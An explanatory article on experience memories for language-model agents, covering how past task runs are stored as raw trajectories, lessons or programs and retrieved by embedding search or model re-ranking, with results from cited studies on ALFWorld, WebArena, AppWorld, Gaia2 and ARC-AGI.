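# Experience memory for LLM agents: learning from past task runs without changing the model's weights

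## What an experience memory is and how it works

An experience memory stores records of tasks that an AI agent has already attempted. It is separate from the language model that drives the agent. When a new task arrives, the agent's software searches the memory for similar past tasks and adds the matching records to the model's input. The model's weights don't change. Whatever the agent learns from past tasks is stored in the memory as text or code that a person can read and edit.

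Such memories exist because language models do not learn from use. Without a memory, an agent that has filled in the same web form a hundred times will have the same trouble with an awkward date field on the next attempt. Retraining the model after every task would be expensive, and customers cannot alter many of the strongest models, which run only on their developers' servers. How much a memory helps depends heavily on which runs it stores and how closely new tasks resemble old ones. An agent that stores everything it does can perform worse than one with a small fixed store.

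### Agents, trajectories and the context window

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed.

An agent is such a model running in a loop. The model writes out an action, say a click on a button or a command for a computer. The surrounding software carries out the action through a tool and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next action. Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, put this into symbols. At step t the agent receives an observation ot and responds with an action at, and a whole attempt at a task leaves the record

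τ = (task, o1, a1, o2, a2, …, oT).

A trajectory is the record of an agent's attempt at a task. It includes whether the attempt succeeded, because the outcome matters for a memory. At each step, the model chooses its action based on the task and everything that has happened so far, including the latest observation.

That history must fit into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, calls the window a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. The newest Claude models have windows of a million tokens, but fifty past runs of 20,000 tokens each would fill one before the new task began. Accuracy also falls as the window fills, an effect known as context rot, so there is reason to select only a little from the memory even when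 more would fit.

Records in the context window can improve the model's work because of in-context learning. A model tends to follow the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if the prompt shows two dates in American order with their European versions, then a third American date, the model will convert the third in the same way. The effect lasts only while the examples stay in the window, so an experience memory supplies them again whenever they seem relevant.

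To choose the examples, many systems rely on text embeddings. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turns each text into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors u and v agree in direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds the products. |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, "book a room" might become (0.8, 0.6), "reserve a meeting room" (0.6, 0.8) and "reset my password" (0.6, −0.8). All three have length 1, so the score equals the numerator. The two room requests score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while "book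 a room" and "reset my password" score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

### One task through the cycle

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, write the store as a set of pairs,

D = {(q1, e1), …, (qN, eN)},

where each q is a task as the user stated it and each e is the agent's execution of that task. One pair is one entry. A made-up office errand shows what happens to D as work comes in.

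Suppose a firm's employees reserve meeting rooms through a web form with two quirks. The list of rooms stays empty until the user picks a building, and the date field doesn't accept typed text, so the user has to pick the date from a pop-up calendar. An employee asks the agent to book a room for six people in the Leeds office on Thursday at 2 p.m. This request is the new task q.

The encoder turns q into a vector. The software compares it with the vectors of q1 to qN and fetches the K entries with the highest scores. K is usually small. Among the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, one that answers questions about hospital records gets four past runs, one that identifies network attacks gets three, and a self-driving agent gets one. With K = 2, the booking agent might get last month's request for a ten-person room in Leeds and an older request for a projector. The comparison covers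 only the wording of the tasks, so a run that went badly scores as high as one that went well if the two requests read the same.

Next the software writes the two entries into the prompt. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues place them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, and distinguish successful runs from failed ones where they can. Last month the agent typed the date four times and reloaded the page twice before it found the calendar. With that record in its prompt, it can pick the building first and open the calendar immediately, and a task that took twenty-three steps now takes nine.

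An evaluator now judges the run. It may be a test in code, a person or another language model. Xiong and colleagues write its verdict as π(q, e), which equals 1 if the pair should enter the store and 0 otherwise. The verdict depends heavily on how much the evaluator can see. If the agent has booked a room in York by mistake, a language model that reads only the final "Your booking is confirmed" page may well pass the run, while a test that compares the booking with the request will fail it.

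If the verdict is 1, the system adds the pair (q, e) to D, and the agent may get this run as an example the next time an employee wants a room in Leeds. The entry can keep the full record or something shorter that a model has drawn from it, such as a tip or a piece of code. If the verdict is 0, the system drops the run, though some designs keep failures as warnings. The system may also delete old entries from time to time because they duplicate others or are out of date. For example, once the firm replaces its booking form, every stored run on the old form describes buttons that no longer exist.

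The output of one run can thus become the input to another. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output also tends to resemble the retrieved output, which they call experience-following. Good runs in the store therefore lead to more good runs, and the York booking, if stored, would lead to more bookings in York.

Many systems run only part of this cycle. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues build their store once, using runs by a scripted expert in most of their experiments, and treat it as read-only. Xiong and colleagues let their store grow but start each agent with 100 or 180 entries; an empty store could not help with the first tasks.

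### Training, summaries and user profiles

A model can also learn from past runs through training. The usual method, fine-tuning, trains a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. What the model learns is then spread across billions of numbers and hard to find again, whereas a person can delete a memory entry with one command. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) list as a strength of their system that users can inspect and correct what the agent has stored and add their own advice. Fine-tuning and memory can also be combined. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues fine-tune models on prompts that contain retrieved runs, so that the models practice using them.

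Compaction is for conversations that have outgrown the context window. A model summarises the earlier parts, and the summary replaces them. This would help the booking agent compare forty rooms in one session, but an agent that started afresh the next morning would not have the summary. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation suggests using compaction and memory together in long-running agents, with compaction keeping the window small and memory preserving information that must not be lost when the conversation is summarised.

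Many products with "memory" in their name mainly store facts about people. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* extracts facts from conversations and keeps a separate collection for each identity, so that a customer-service agent, for instance, can recall someone's past support tickets and product preferences. A fact of this kind, such as an employee's preference for rooms with a window, helps an agent choose which room to book but doesn't help it with the calendar. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a product with separate strategies for facts, conversation summaries, user preferences and episodes, and only the strategy for episodes counts as an experience memory.

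Researchers often classify an agent's memories with terms from psychology, though the labels are loose and little depends on them. Episodic memory records particular events, such as the run that booked the Leeds room. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as which buildings the Leeds office has. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as the order in which to fill in the form. An experience memory starts out episodic, but its contents can change category as a model works on them. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent reviews three failed attempts at a coding problem, finds that it keeps forgetting to handle an empty list, and stores that insight as semantic memory. Xiong and colleagues define procedural memory to include explicit rules and guidelines, so "always check for empty inputs" would be procedural under their definition.

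### Where the idea comes from

Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s, used the same basic scheme. A case-based system tackled a new problem by finding a similar solved one, adapting its solution, checking the result and storing it as a new case. Engineers usually had to specify by hand what a case contained and how to adapt it. A language model can read a past case as ordinary text and do much of the adapting itself.

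*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives a language-model agent a memory that usually holds one to three written reflections. One model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure another model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent then retries the task with the reflection in its prompt. Each reflection is used only for the task that produced it. Over 12 consecutive trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require reasoning over several Wikipedia articles, adding written reflections produced a gain 8 percentage points larger than showing the agent its latest attempt. However, the HotpotQA agent was told after every attempt whether its answer matched the correct one, and agents in real use seldom get that feedback.

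*Voyager* (2023) carried results from one task to the next. Its agent plays Minecraft, an open-ended exploration and building game, by writing programs. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one component proposes tasks, a second writes JavaScript code to perform them, and a critic checks whether each task is complete and sends failures back with comments. Programs that pass go into a skill library, where later, larger programs can use them. The agent could also use its library for unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world.

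ExpeL, a system by Zhao and colleagues, combines cross-task storage with written lessons. The agent first practises on training tasks, retrying after failures as in Reflexion, and stores both successful and failed runs. A language model then compares the failed runs with the successful ones and writes general insights. Each insight starts with a count of two. The count rises when the model upvotes or improves the insight after reading more runs, and falls when the model downvotes it. An insight is deleted when its count reaches zero. On a new task, the agent gets one attempt, with the full list of insights and the most similar successful runs in its prompt. In ALFWorld, it completed 59% of tasks, compared with 40% for the same kind of agent given only a fixed set of examples.

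On HotpotQA, some of ExpeL's gain came from outside the agent's own experience. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, but the stronger GPT-4 wrote the insights. The success rate was 39% with GPT-4's insights, 32% with GPT-3.5's, and 28% without ExpeL. Because a memory can contain knowledge from a stronger model as well as lessons from the agent's past runs, researchers have to separate the two effects before attributing a gain to experience.

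### Memory in current products

The commercial product closest to the cycle above is probably Amazon's. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* describes a service that detects when an episode is complete, records the user's intent and an assessment, and writes reflections that span several episodes. AWS advises developers to search for the most similar episodes whenever a new task starts. Anthropic's memory tool gives the model a directory of files to check before a task and update during it. Another feature, which Anthropic's *Dreams* describes as a research preview, rebuilds such a store using up to 100 past sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that this feature raised completion rates roughly sixfold in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses agents for legal work, but gives no starting rate. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can turn earlier sessions into local files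 on recurring workflows and known pitfalls, though OpenAI's *Memories* lists the feature as off by default. Claude Code's automatic notes, which are on by default in local sessions, are closer to a user profile because they cover the user's preferences and corrections and the state of the project, and leave out debugging fixes.

### The test environments

Much of the evidence on experience memories comes from a handful of simulated environments and puzzle sets:

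- ALFWorld is a household described in text, where the agent does chores of six types, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, and either succeeds or fails.
- ScienceWorld sets tasks from an elementary-school science curriculum, also in text, and scores partial progress.
- WebShop is an imitation shopping site on which the agent has to find and buy an item that matches a written request.
- AppWorld simulates everyday apps, for payments or music for example, which the agent operates by writing code.
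- ARC-AGI is a family of abstract puzzles; in the original version the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

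## What gets stored

An entry in an experience memory can be the full record of a run, a shortened version of that record, a lesson written in prose, or a program. The choice affects how many past runs fit into the context window and how easy it is to tell when an entry is wrong.

### One run in four forms

Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, use online shopping as their example. An agent tries to check out, gets an error because the account has no payment method, adds one and tries again. A made-up run of this kind, kept as a raw trajectory, might look like this:

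```
Task: Order the kettle in my cart.
1. get_cart_items()          -> kettle, blue, 1.7 litres, £32.00
2. checkout()                -> error: payment method required
   (reasoning: no card seems to be set up; look before retrying)
3. get_payment_methods()     -> none
4. add_payment_method(card)  -> saved
5. checkout()                -> order 80213 placed
Outcome: success
```

A shortened trajectory keeps only the steps that led to the order:

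```
Task: Order the kettle in my cart.
get_payment_methods()     -> none
add_payment_method(card)  -> saved
checkout()                -> order placed
```

A lesson turns the run into a general rule:

```
When a task involves a checkout, call get_payment_methods() first.
If the account has no payment method, add one before checking out.
```

A program carries out the steps itself:

```
def buy_cart(card):
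    if not get_cart_items():
        return "cart is empty"
    if not get_payment_methods():
        add_payment_method(card)
    return checkout()
```

The raw record is the longest of the four, even though each of the shop's replies is only a few words long. An agent that works on real web pages receives far more text at every step.

### Raw trajectories

Storing a raw trajectory takes no extra work, since the agent's software already has the record, but it is usually the form that takes the most tokens to read. In *PlugMem*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent on an unfamiliar shopping site needs to know how to search, filter and check out. A raw trajectory buries that knowledge in full-page observations with thousands of irrelevant tokens.

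The record accurately preserves everything that happened in the run, but it doesn't establish whether the run succeeded. Even a successful run can contain steps that a later agent shouldn't copy, such as the failed first checkout in the kettle run.

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested how well an agent can perform using its own raw trajectories. The agent starts with a few runs written by people (18 for ALFWorld) and practises on training tasks. It stores only its successful runs, because failed runs usually mix good steps with bad ones that the system would first have to separate. Before each action, the agent gets excerpts from the most similar stored runs (six in ALFWorld). The researchers measured success on separate test tasks, using the small model GPT-4o-mini.

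On ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 73% with the human examples alone to 89%. It rose from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements into new ones, and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database. The larger GPT-4o reached 88% on ALFWorld with only the human examples. Most of the improvement came early. After 100 training tasks the ALFWorld agent was at 84%, and another 3,400 tasks added five points. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute this to the growing store, because the agent retrieves any one run less often as more are added. On Wordcraft, an agent that began with an empty store improved with practice, but after 4,000 tasks it had still not caught up with one that began with a few human examples.

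Stores that grew from the same tasks turned out unequal. A model's output varies from run to run, and an early success with a poor strategy becomes an example for later runs. Sarukkai and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, five agents build separate stores in parallel. After 10 tasks, then 20, 40 and so on, the system replaces the store with the worst recent success rate by a copy of the best. The other remedy scores individual runs. The score of a stored run τ is

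Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

The sums cover every task i for which the agent retrieved τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the agent retrieved τ during that task. Suppose the agent retrieved the kettle run six times in one task it completed, three times in another it completed, and three times in one it failed. Then Q = (6 + 3) / (6 + 3 + 3) = 0.75. For each training task, the final store keeps only the successful run with the highest score across the five stores.

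Scoring individual runs raised the Wordcraft result from 64% to 72%, but the ALFWorld result only from 89% to 90%. The two remedies together gave the best ALFWorld result, 93%, after 3,500 training tasks. After only 100 tasks they gave 81%, less than keeping every success, probably because the quality estimates were still too noisy. Five parallel stores also need five times as many model calls during practice. Q measures only a correlation, so a run that the agent retrieves mainly for easy tasks will score well whether or not it helps.

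### Shortened trajectories

A system can shorten a run before storing it or when retrieving it. Sarukkai and colleagues store full runs and shorten them at retrieval. Their software finds the step in an old run that most resembles the agent's current situation and copies a window of up to five steps around it into the prompt. While the agent writes its initial plan, it sees only the goals and plans of old runs.

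In one version of their system, Fang and colleagues shorten runs when storing them. A model divides each run into phases, such as logging in or fetching a list, and notes which steps each phase covers. Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system for web agents, goes further and turns successful runs into general routines. Yang and colleagues instead have a model condense the material after retrieval to suit the current task. They report that this cuts the memory's share of the prompt by a factor of ten to a hundred, though it adds a step for a model.

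The main danger in shortening a run is cutting the step that explains the others. The short version of the kettle run leaves out the error message, so an agent that later gets the same error has nothing to match it to. A five-step window can also miss an early action that a later one depended on.

If the system keeps the full record, software can check that every line of an excerpt appears in it. A summary in a model's own words needs a closer reading because it may describe steps that never happened. Yang and colleagues keep the original trace for each condensed entry as evidence.

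### Lessons in prose

To produce a lesson, a model reads a finished run and its outcome, then writes a rule for later tasks. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose store starts empty. After each task, the model that powers the agent labels the run a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer. It then writes at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. The items describe strategies that worked or, if the run failed, give warnings and ways to avoid the mistake. The model is instructed to write lessons that don't depend on a particular website or request.

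In one task on a shopping site, agents had to find the date of the user's first purchase. An agent without memory looked at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest purchase. The agent with memory followed a hint from earlier tasks, went to the full order history and found the right date.

Ouyang and colleagues compared their lessons with raw trajectories and with the routines of Agent Workflow Memory, using the same retrieval method for all three. They tested web agents on WebArena (684 tasks on imitation websites) and coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified (500 bugs in real software). The table gives success rates in per cent.

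| Test and model | No memory | Raw trajectories | Routines | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | not tested | 38.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | not tested | 57.4 |

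Part of the lead came from failures, which the raw store left out. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, the agent completed 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added, a difference of six tasks. With raw trajectories from successes alone, it completed 40.6%, so most of the lead remained when both stores used only successes. Adding raw trajectories from failures raised this only to 41.7%.

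The lessons also added few tokens. An average task took about 50,800 tokens without memory, 58,500 with raw trajectories and 53,100 with lessons, including the tokens for judging runs and writing the lessons. The agent with lessons needed fewer steps, which offset part of the extra token use.

A lesson is harder to check than a record. On the shopping tasks, the judge's verdict matched the true outcome only 72.7% of the time. Success rates were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, so the system seems to tolerate wrong labels fairly well. But a lesson can be wrong even when the label is right. A model that reads the kettle run, which did succeed, could wrongly conclude that checkout fails the first time and that the agent should try again.

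Fang and colleagues, who work at IBM, try to prevent such mistakes by tracing each outcome back to the decision behind it. A run may fail at step 15 because of a choice at step 3. Their system first sorts the agent's written reasoning into analysis, planning, validation and reflection. A model then works backwards from the outcome to find the immediate cause, the recent decisions that made it possible and the root cause. For the kettle run, it might give the missing payment method as the immediate cause of the error, and the agent's failure to check for one as the root cause. The kind of tip that the system writes depends on how the run went:

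- After a clean success, it writes a strategy tip, such as checking the cart, the address and the payment method before starting a checkout.
- After an error that the agent repaired, it writes a recovery tip, such as adding a payment method before retrying a failed checkout.
- After a success by a roundabout route, it writes an optimisation tip, such as clearing a cart with one call to empty_cart() instead of removing the items one by one.

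Each tip includes concrete steps, a condition for using it and a reference to the source run, so a person who doubts the tip can look up that run.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, tips about individual phases of a run raised the share of held-out AppWorld tasks completed from 69.6% to 73.2%. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually of three variants each, and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. The tips seem to have improved the agent's consistency more than the number of tasks it could do at all. Fang and colleagues did not test their system without the tracing step, so it is unclear how much that step contributes. In one setting, tips about whole runs, taken from at most three similar past tasks, lowered the share of completed tasks to 66.7%, below the share with no memory.

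Some lessons are too specific to the run that produced them. Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *ArcMemo* with the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. One of their early lessons combined counting, drawing columns and sorting in one rule, which is awkward to apply to a puzzle that needs only sorting. They tried two formats. The simpler one pairs a situation with a suggestion. The other borrows from programming and describes a concept with its parameters, output type, cues for recognising when it applies and implementation notes. A parameter can itself be a procedure. For example, "sort objects" takes the sorting rule as a parameter, so a single entry can cover sorting by size and by colour.

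With these concepts, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 59.3% on 100 puzzles, against 55.2% without memory and 56.7% with the simpler format. When the model could retry each puzzle twice with feedback, the lead over no memory shrank to less than two points. These results are better evidence about the format than about learning from experience, because the concepts came from 160 solutions written by people. Ho and colleagues also let the simpler store grow during the test with the agent's own solutions. This raised the official score only after two retries, from 67.7% to 70.0%.

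General entries, though, may help the model less than detailed ones. In a small trial on ten puzzles, the model solved four with the most detailed entries and generally fewer as the entries became vaguer. But a precisely described situation is harder to match to a new puzzle, so the most useful entries may also be the hardest to find.

### Lessons against raw trajectories

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) compared lessons with raw trajectories on Gaia2, a simulated phone environment with 12 apps and 101 tools. The agent gathered experience in eight simulated worlds and was tested in two others with the same apps but different contacts, files and calendar events. After each run, a model analysed what had gone right or wrong and wrote a guideline with a trigger and an action. In one run, for example, the agent rescheduled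 a calendar event by creating a new one but did not delete the original. The resulting guideline was to create the new event and delete the old one. The agent later cited this guideline while replacing a series of wine tastings with other events, a different task with the same pitfall.

An agent based on GPT-5-mini averaged a 56.1% success rate across two kinds of task with 20 lessons in its prompt, compared with 48.3% without memory and 46.4% with raw trajectories.

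Allard and colleagues then compared lessons with raw trajectories from the same number of past runs. With about 20 runs, lessons led by 5.5 percentage points on Execution tasks, which require several actions in the apps. With 40 runs, they led by 23.8 points on Search tasks, which require finding information. However, raw trajectories from 40 runs take up far more of the context window than 40 lessons, and Allard and colleagues note that the trajectories approach the length at which models begin to handle inputs badly. Context rot may explain part of the 23.8 points, but it probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since lessons also led with fewer runs and, according to Allard and colleagues, at equal token counts. The test had only 48 Execution tasks and 28 Search tasks, so the two gaps amount to about three and seven tasks.

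Lessons can also be long. The 20 lessons added about 20,000 tokens to a 12,000-token system prompt, and the model received them again at every turn, which nearly doubled the number of input tokens. The bill rose less, by 40%, because repeated text was discounted. That increase includes the cost of writing and selecting the lessons.

Raw trajectories did much better for Sarukkai and colleagues. With 100 training tasks, their agent scored 84% on ALFWorld, compared with 79% for AutoGuide, a system that writes guidelines, though the two used different models. The difference between the test environments may explain much of this. ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so an old run often fits a new task almost step for step, and the agent saw short excerpts chosen anew for each action. On Gaia2, the names and dates in an old run were useless in the test worlds. Knowledge of the tools did carry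 over, for instance that the email tool rejects names and accepts only addresses, and a lesson makes such knowledge explicit. All these lessons were also written directly from a run and not revised afterward. Raw trajectories can work better than lessons that a model rewrites repeatedly.

### Programs

An agent can write a program during or after a run, fix it until it works, and later use it with a single call. The call takes only a few tokens however long the program is, but the agent may have to read the code first to know what it does. A program covers only the cases its author provided for. The kettle program, for example, has no instructions for an item that has sold out.

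The great advantage of a program is that a computer can test it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) gives an example from a set of games played on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to find out what each action does. Every game has several levels, and the layout and the winning condition can change between levels.

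An early version of Wu and colleagues' agent kept its memory as prose and summarised it repeatedly, reducing 2,416 entries to 106. The agent inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. It filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and then treated it as fact. Wu and colleagues point out that if the agent had written the rule as a function that predicts the game's next state, it could have tested the function against the recorded game. Their later agents do this. A log outside the prompt, up to 24.9 megabytes in size, records every action and the grid that followed. The agents write scripts that read the log and simulate the game, and a mismatch between the two shows that a rule is wrong.

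The lesson from the kettle run can be put in the same form:

```
def checkout_succeeds(payment_methods):
    return len(payment_methods) > 0
```

The record contains two checkouts. The first failed when the account had no payment method, and the second succeeded after one had been added. Both results fit the rule that checkout requires a payment method, but they also fit the rule that a second attempt always succeeds. To refute the latter, the record would need a second attempt that failed, such as one made without a payment method. The record also can't be used to test the whole buy_cart program, because it contains the shop's responses only to the actions the agent took. Testing the program would require a test copy of the shop.

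Wu and colleagues did not compare prose and code in a controlled experiment, and their later agents kept prose notes alongside the scripts. The notes still caused problems. In one game, an agent recorded that the player occupied two cells, wrongly changed this to one, and went back to two eighty actions later. The wrong correction stayed in the file and was not marked as withdrawn.

Scripts also had problems when the level changed. In one game, the correct direction for a mirrored control reversed on level 5 and again on level 6. Three agents based on Claude Opus 5 reused the level 4 direction on level 5. Replaying level 4 could not have exposed the problem, because the direction was correct there. Two of the agents then made the direction a parameter to be set on each level, and found the right value within a few actions on level 6. The third only changed the stored value and failed again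 on level 6.

Across seven runs with three different models, agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before the level changed, often because the code contained details such as the size of the current board. They could safely discard scripts in these games because the log still held the evidence they needed to rewrite the rules. A library of programs is likely to be more useful where the same puzzles recur.

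## How past runs are retrieved for a new task

A store may hold hundreds of entries, and retrieval selects the few to give the model. Systems differ in what they compare with the new task, whether a second model checks the ranking, and how often they search.

### Search keys

A search key is the text that represents an entry during the search. It can differ from the text the model later reads. For the kettle run, the key could be the request ("Order the kettle in my cart"), the situation at one step ("checkout failed: payment method required") or a description of when the entry applies ("the task involves a checkout").

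Suppose the next request is "Send my sister something nice for her birthday". Its wording has little in common with the kettle request, so a search on task text may well miss the run. A search on the current state will find it once the agent gets the same error, but by then it has already made the mistake. A description of when the entry applies could match from the start, if the search links sending a present with buying one. However, a model has to write that description in advance and may describe the wrong situation.

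The simplest way to search is by task text, which Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues use when they search once per task. When they search at every step, they compare the run so far with whole stored runs. The game-playing agent in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) searches with its current observation, which needs no extra model call. In *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), Cao, Deng and colleagues compared four kinds of key and got the best results from descriptions of when to use an entry.

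### Similarity scores

Most of these systems rank the entries by cosine similarity, (q · k) / (|q| |k|), where q is the query's vector and k is the vector of an entry's key. An older alternative, BM25, scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

The wrong entry can get the highest score. For example, suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to "heat an apple and put it in the fridge". Its store holds one run each of two tasks, "cool an apple and put it in the fridge" and "heat a potato and put it on the counter". To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector here records only which of seven words appear in the text: heat, cool, put, apple, potato, fridge and counter.

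```
new task          (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0)
cool the apple    (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0)
heat the potato   (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1)
```

Each vector contains four ones, so its length is √4 = 2. The new task shares three words with the apple run, which scores 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75. It shares two with the potato run, which scores 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. With K = 1, the agent gets only the apple run, which never uses the microwave, although the potato run has the procedure it needs. If a model first removes the object names, the new task and the potato run both become "find, heat, place" and score 1. The apple run becomes "find, cool, place" and scores 2/3.

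Real encoders capture more than shared words, but they can make the same mistake. Krishnan (2025) found in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* that embedding searches confused cleaning, heating and cooling in ALFWorld. The store held 78 runs by a scripted expert, and half of the 36 queries involved objects that did not appear in it. GPT-5 judged whether each retrieved run followed a relevant procedure. The table gives the mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every relevant run ranks above every irrelevant one.

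| What the search compares | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 0.815 | 0.469 |
| Embeddings of the actions | 0.756 | 0.488 |
| Embeddings of the actions and task details | 0.794 | 0.565 |
| Embeddings of summaries without objects | 0.754 | 0.671 |

The summaries ranked last on familiar objects but first on new ones. Krishnan attributes the weakness of the other embeddings partly to the encoder, which averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text. Averaging loses most information about order, so "take, heat, place" and "heat, take, place" get nearly the same vector.

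The size of the drop is uncertain. The store contained fewer relevant runs for the queries with new objects, which alone would lower the scores. Krishnan's follow-up test fixed this imbalance but did not include the summaries. People also agreed only weakly with GPT-5 about which runs were relevant.

### Re-ranking the candidates

Comparing vectors takes much less compute than having a language model read every entry, so some systems use an embedding search to make a shortlist and a language model to choose from it.

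Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, tested this with 623 successful runs from AppWorld, WebArena and a third environment. They wrote 2,391 new tasks by changing names, dates and other details in the stored ones. The embedding search put the original run among the top five for 95.6% of the new tasks, but in first place for only 78.9%. When a model chose from the five using short summaries, it picked the original for 91.7%. The agent completed 62.3% of tasks with the model's choice, 56.1% with the top-scoring run and 44.8% with a random one of the five. Because nearly every new task closely resembled a stored one, the search was probably easier than in ordinary use.

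The shortlist can also make the model's choice more accurate. *Hippo* (2026) reports a replay of 752 recorded searches on WebArena, whose tasks come from templates. In 363 of the searches, the store held at least one entry from the same template as the new task. The nearest entry matched the template in 59.8% of these cases. A model choosing from the five nearest entries picked a match in 75.2% of them, while one choosing from the entire store picked a match in 47.8%. The replay did not run the agent again, so the shortlist's effect on task success is unknown.

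Re-ranking can also use an entry's track record. The system in *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) combines similarity with a usefulness score learned from earlier runs. It adds an exploration term based on retrieval counts, so that an entry that has rarely been retrieved still has a chance of being selected.

### Embedding search or a language model

Allard and colleagues compared the two methods separately on Gaia2, the simulated phone environment, using a store of lessons from 244 practice tasks. The embedding search used a small encoder to compare the new task with the old ones. In the other method, GPT-5.2 read both the old tasks and the lessons. It was prompted to break the new task into sub-tasks, then choose the k most relevant lessons, considering variety and how informative the advice was. The table gives percentage success rates averaged over Execution and Search tasks. Without memory,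 the rate was 48.3%.

| Lessons in the prompt (k) | Embedding search | Ranking by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 53.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| 20 | 53.3 | 56.1 |

Both methods did best with 20 lessons, the largest number tested. GPT-5.2 did better than embeddings at every k above 1 in the table, which is some evidence in its favour. But their best results, 56.1% for GPT-5.2 and 53.3% for embeddings, differ by only five successes out of 228 runs per method (three attempts at each of 76 test tasks). The embedding results also varied by several points without a clear trend, from 46.7% with two lessons to 53.0% with four and 49.5% with five. Allard and colleagues picked the best k on the test tasks themselves, so both of the best figures may be somewhat too high. Random selection reached 53.8%, although it needed 40 to 60 lessons.

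If the lead is real, it may be because GPT-5.2 is far larger than the encoder, which has 0.6 billion parameters, or because GPT-5.2 had more text to go on. The embedding search found old tasks that used the same tools, such as the calendar, but these did not always involve the same mistakes. Having the encoder also search the text of the lessons would help separate the two explanations.

The results slightly favour ranking by a language model when the store is small. The ranking calls added little to the cost of a full test run, $1.38 out of $21.40. For a large store, the evidence from *Hippo* favours an embedding search, after which a model chooses from the results.

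### When to search

The simplest schedule is to search once, before the agent's first action. Allard and colleagues put the results in the system prompt, as do Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues. Because this text stays the same throughout the task, the model can process it once and reuse that work at each turn. A single search fails when the agent's needs become clear only later. For instance, nothing in a shopping request suggests that the account has no payment method.

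An agent that searches its memory at every step can retrieve help when it becomes relevant. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may need a general procedure while planning and exact parameters when it calls a tool. However, each change to the memory text means the model must process the prompt again.

Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues tested both schedules on ALFWorld with Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, and four retrieved runs at a time. Overall success was almost the same, 64.2% with one search and 63.8% with a search at every step. On the three easier types of chore, repeated searches raised success from 63.5% to 70.6%. On the harder ones (heating an object, cooling one, or moving two), they lowered it from 65.0% to 55.7%. The researchers suggest that this drop comes from "context churn", in which the agent's past actions stay in the prompt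 but the examples that led to them disappear. When the store contained only runs of the harder types, repeated searches raised success on those chores slightly, from 62.8% to 65.6%. Searching at every step therefore seems to need a store that closely matches the task.

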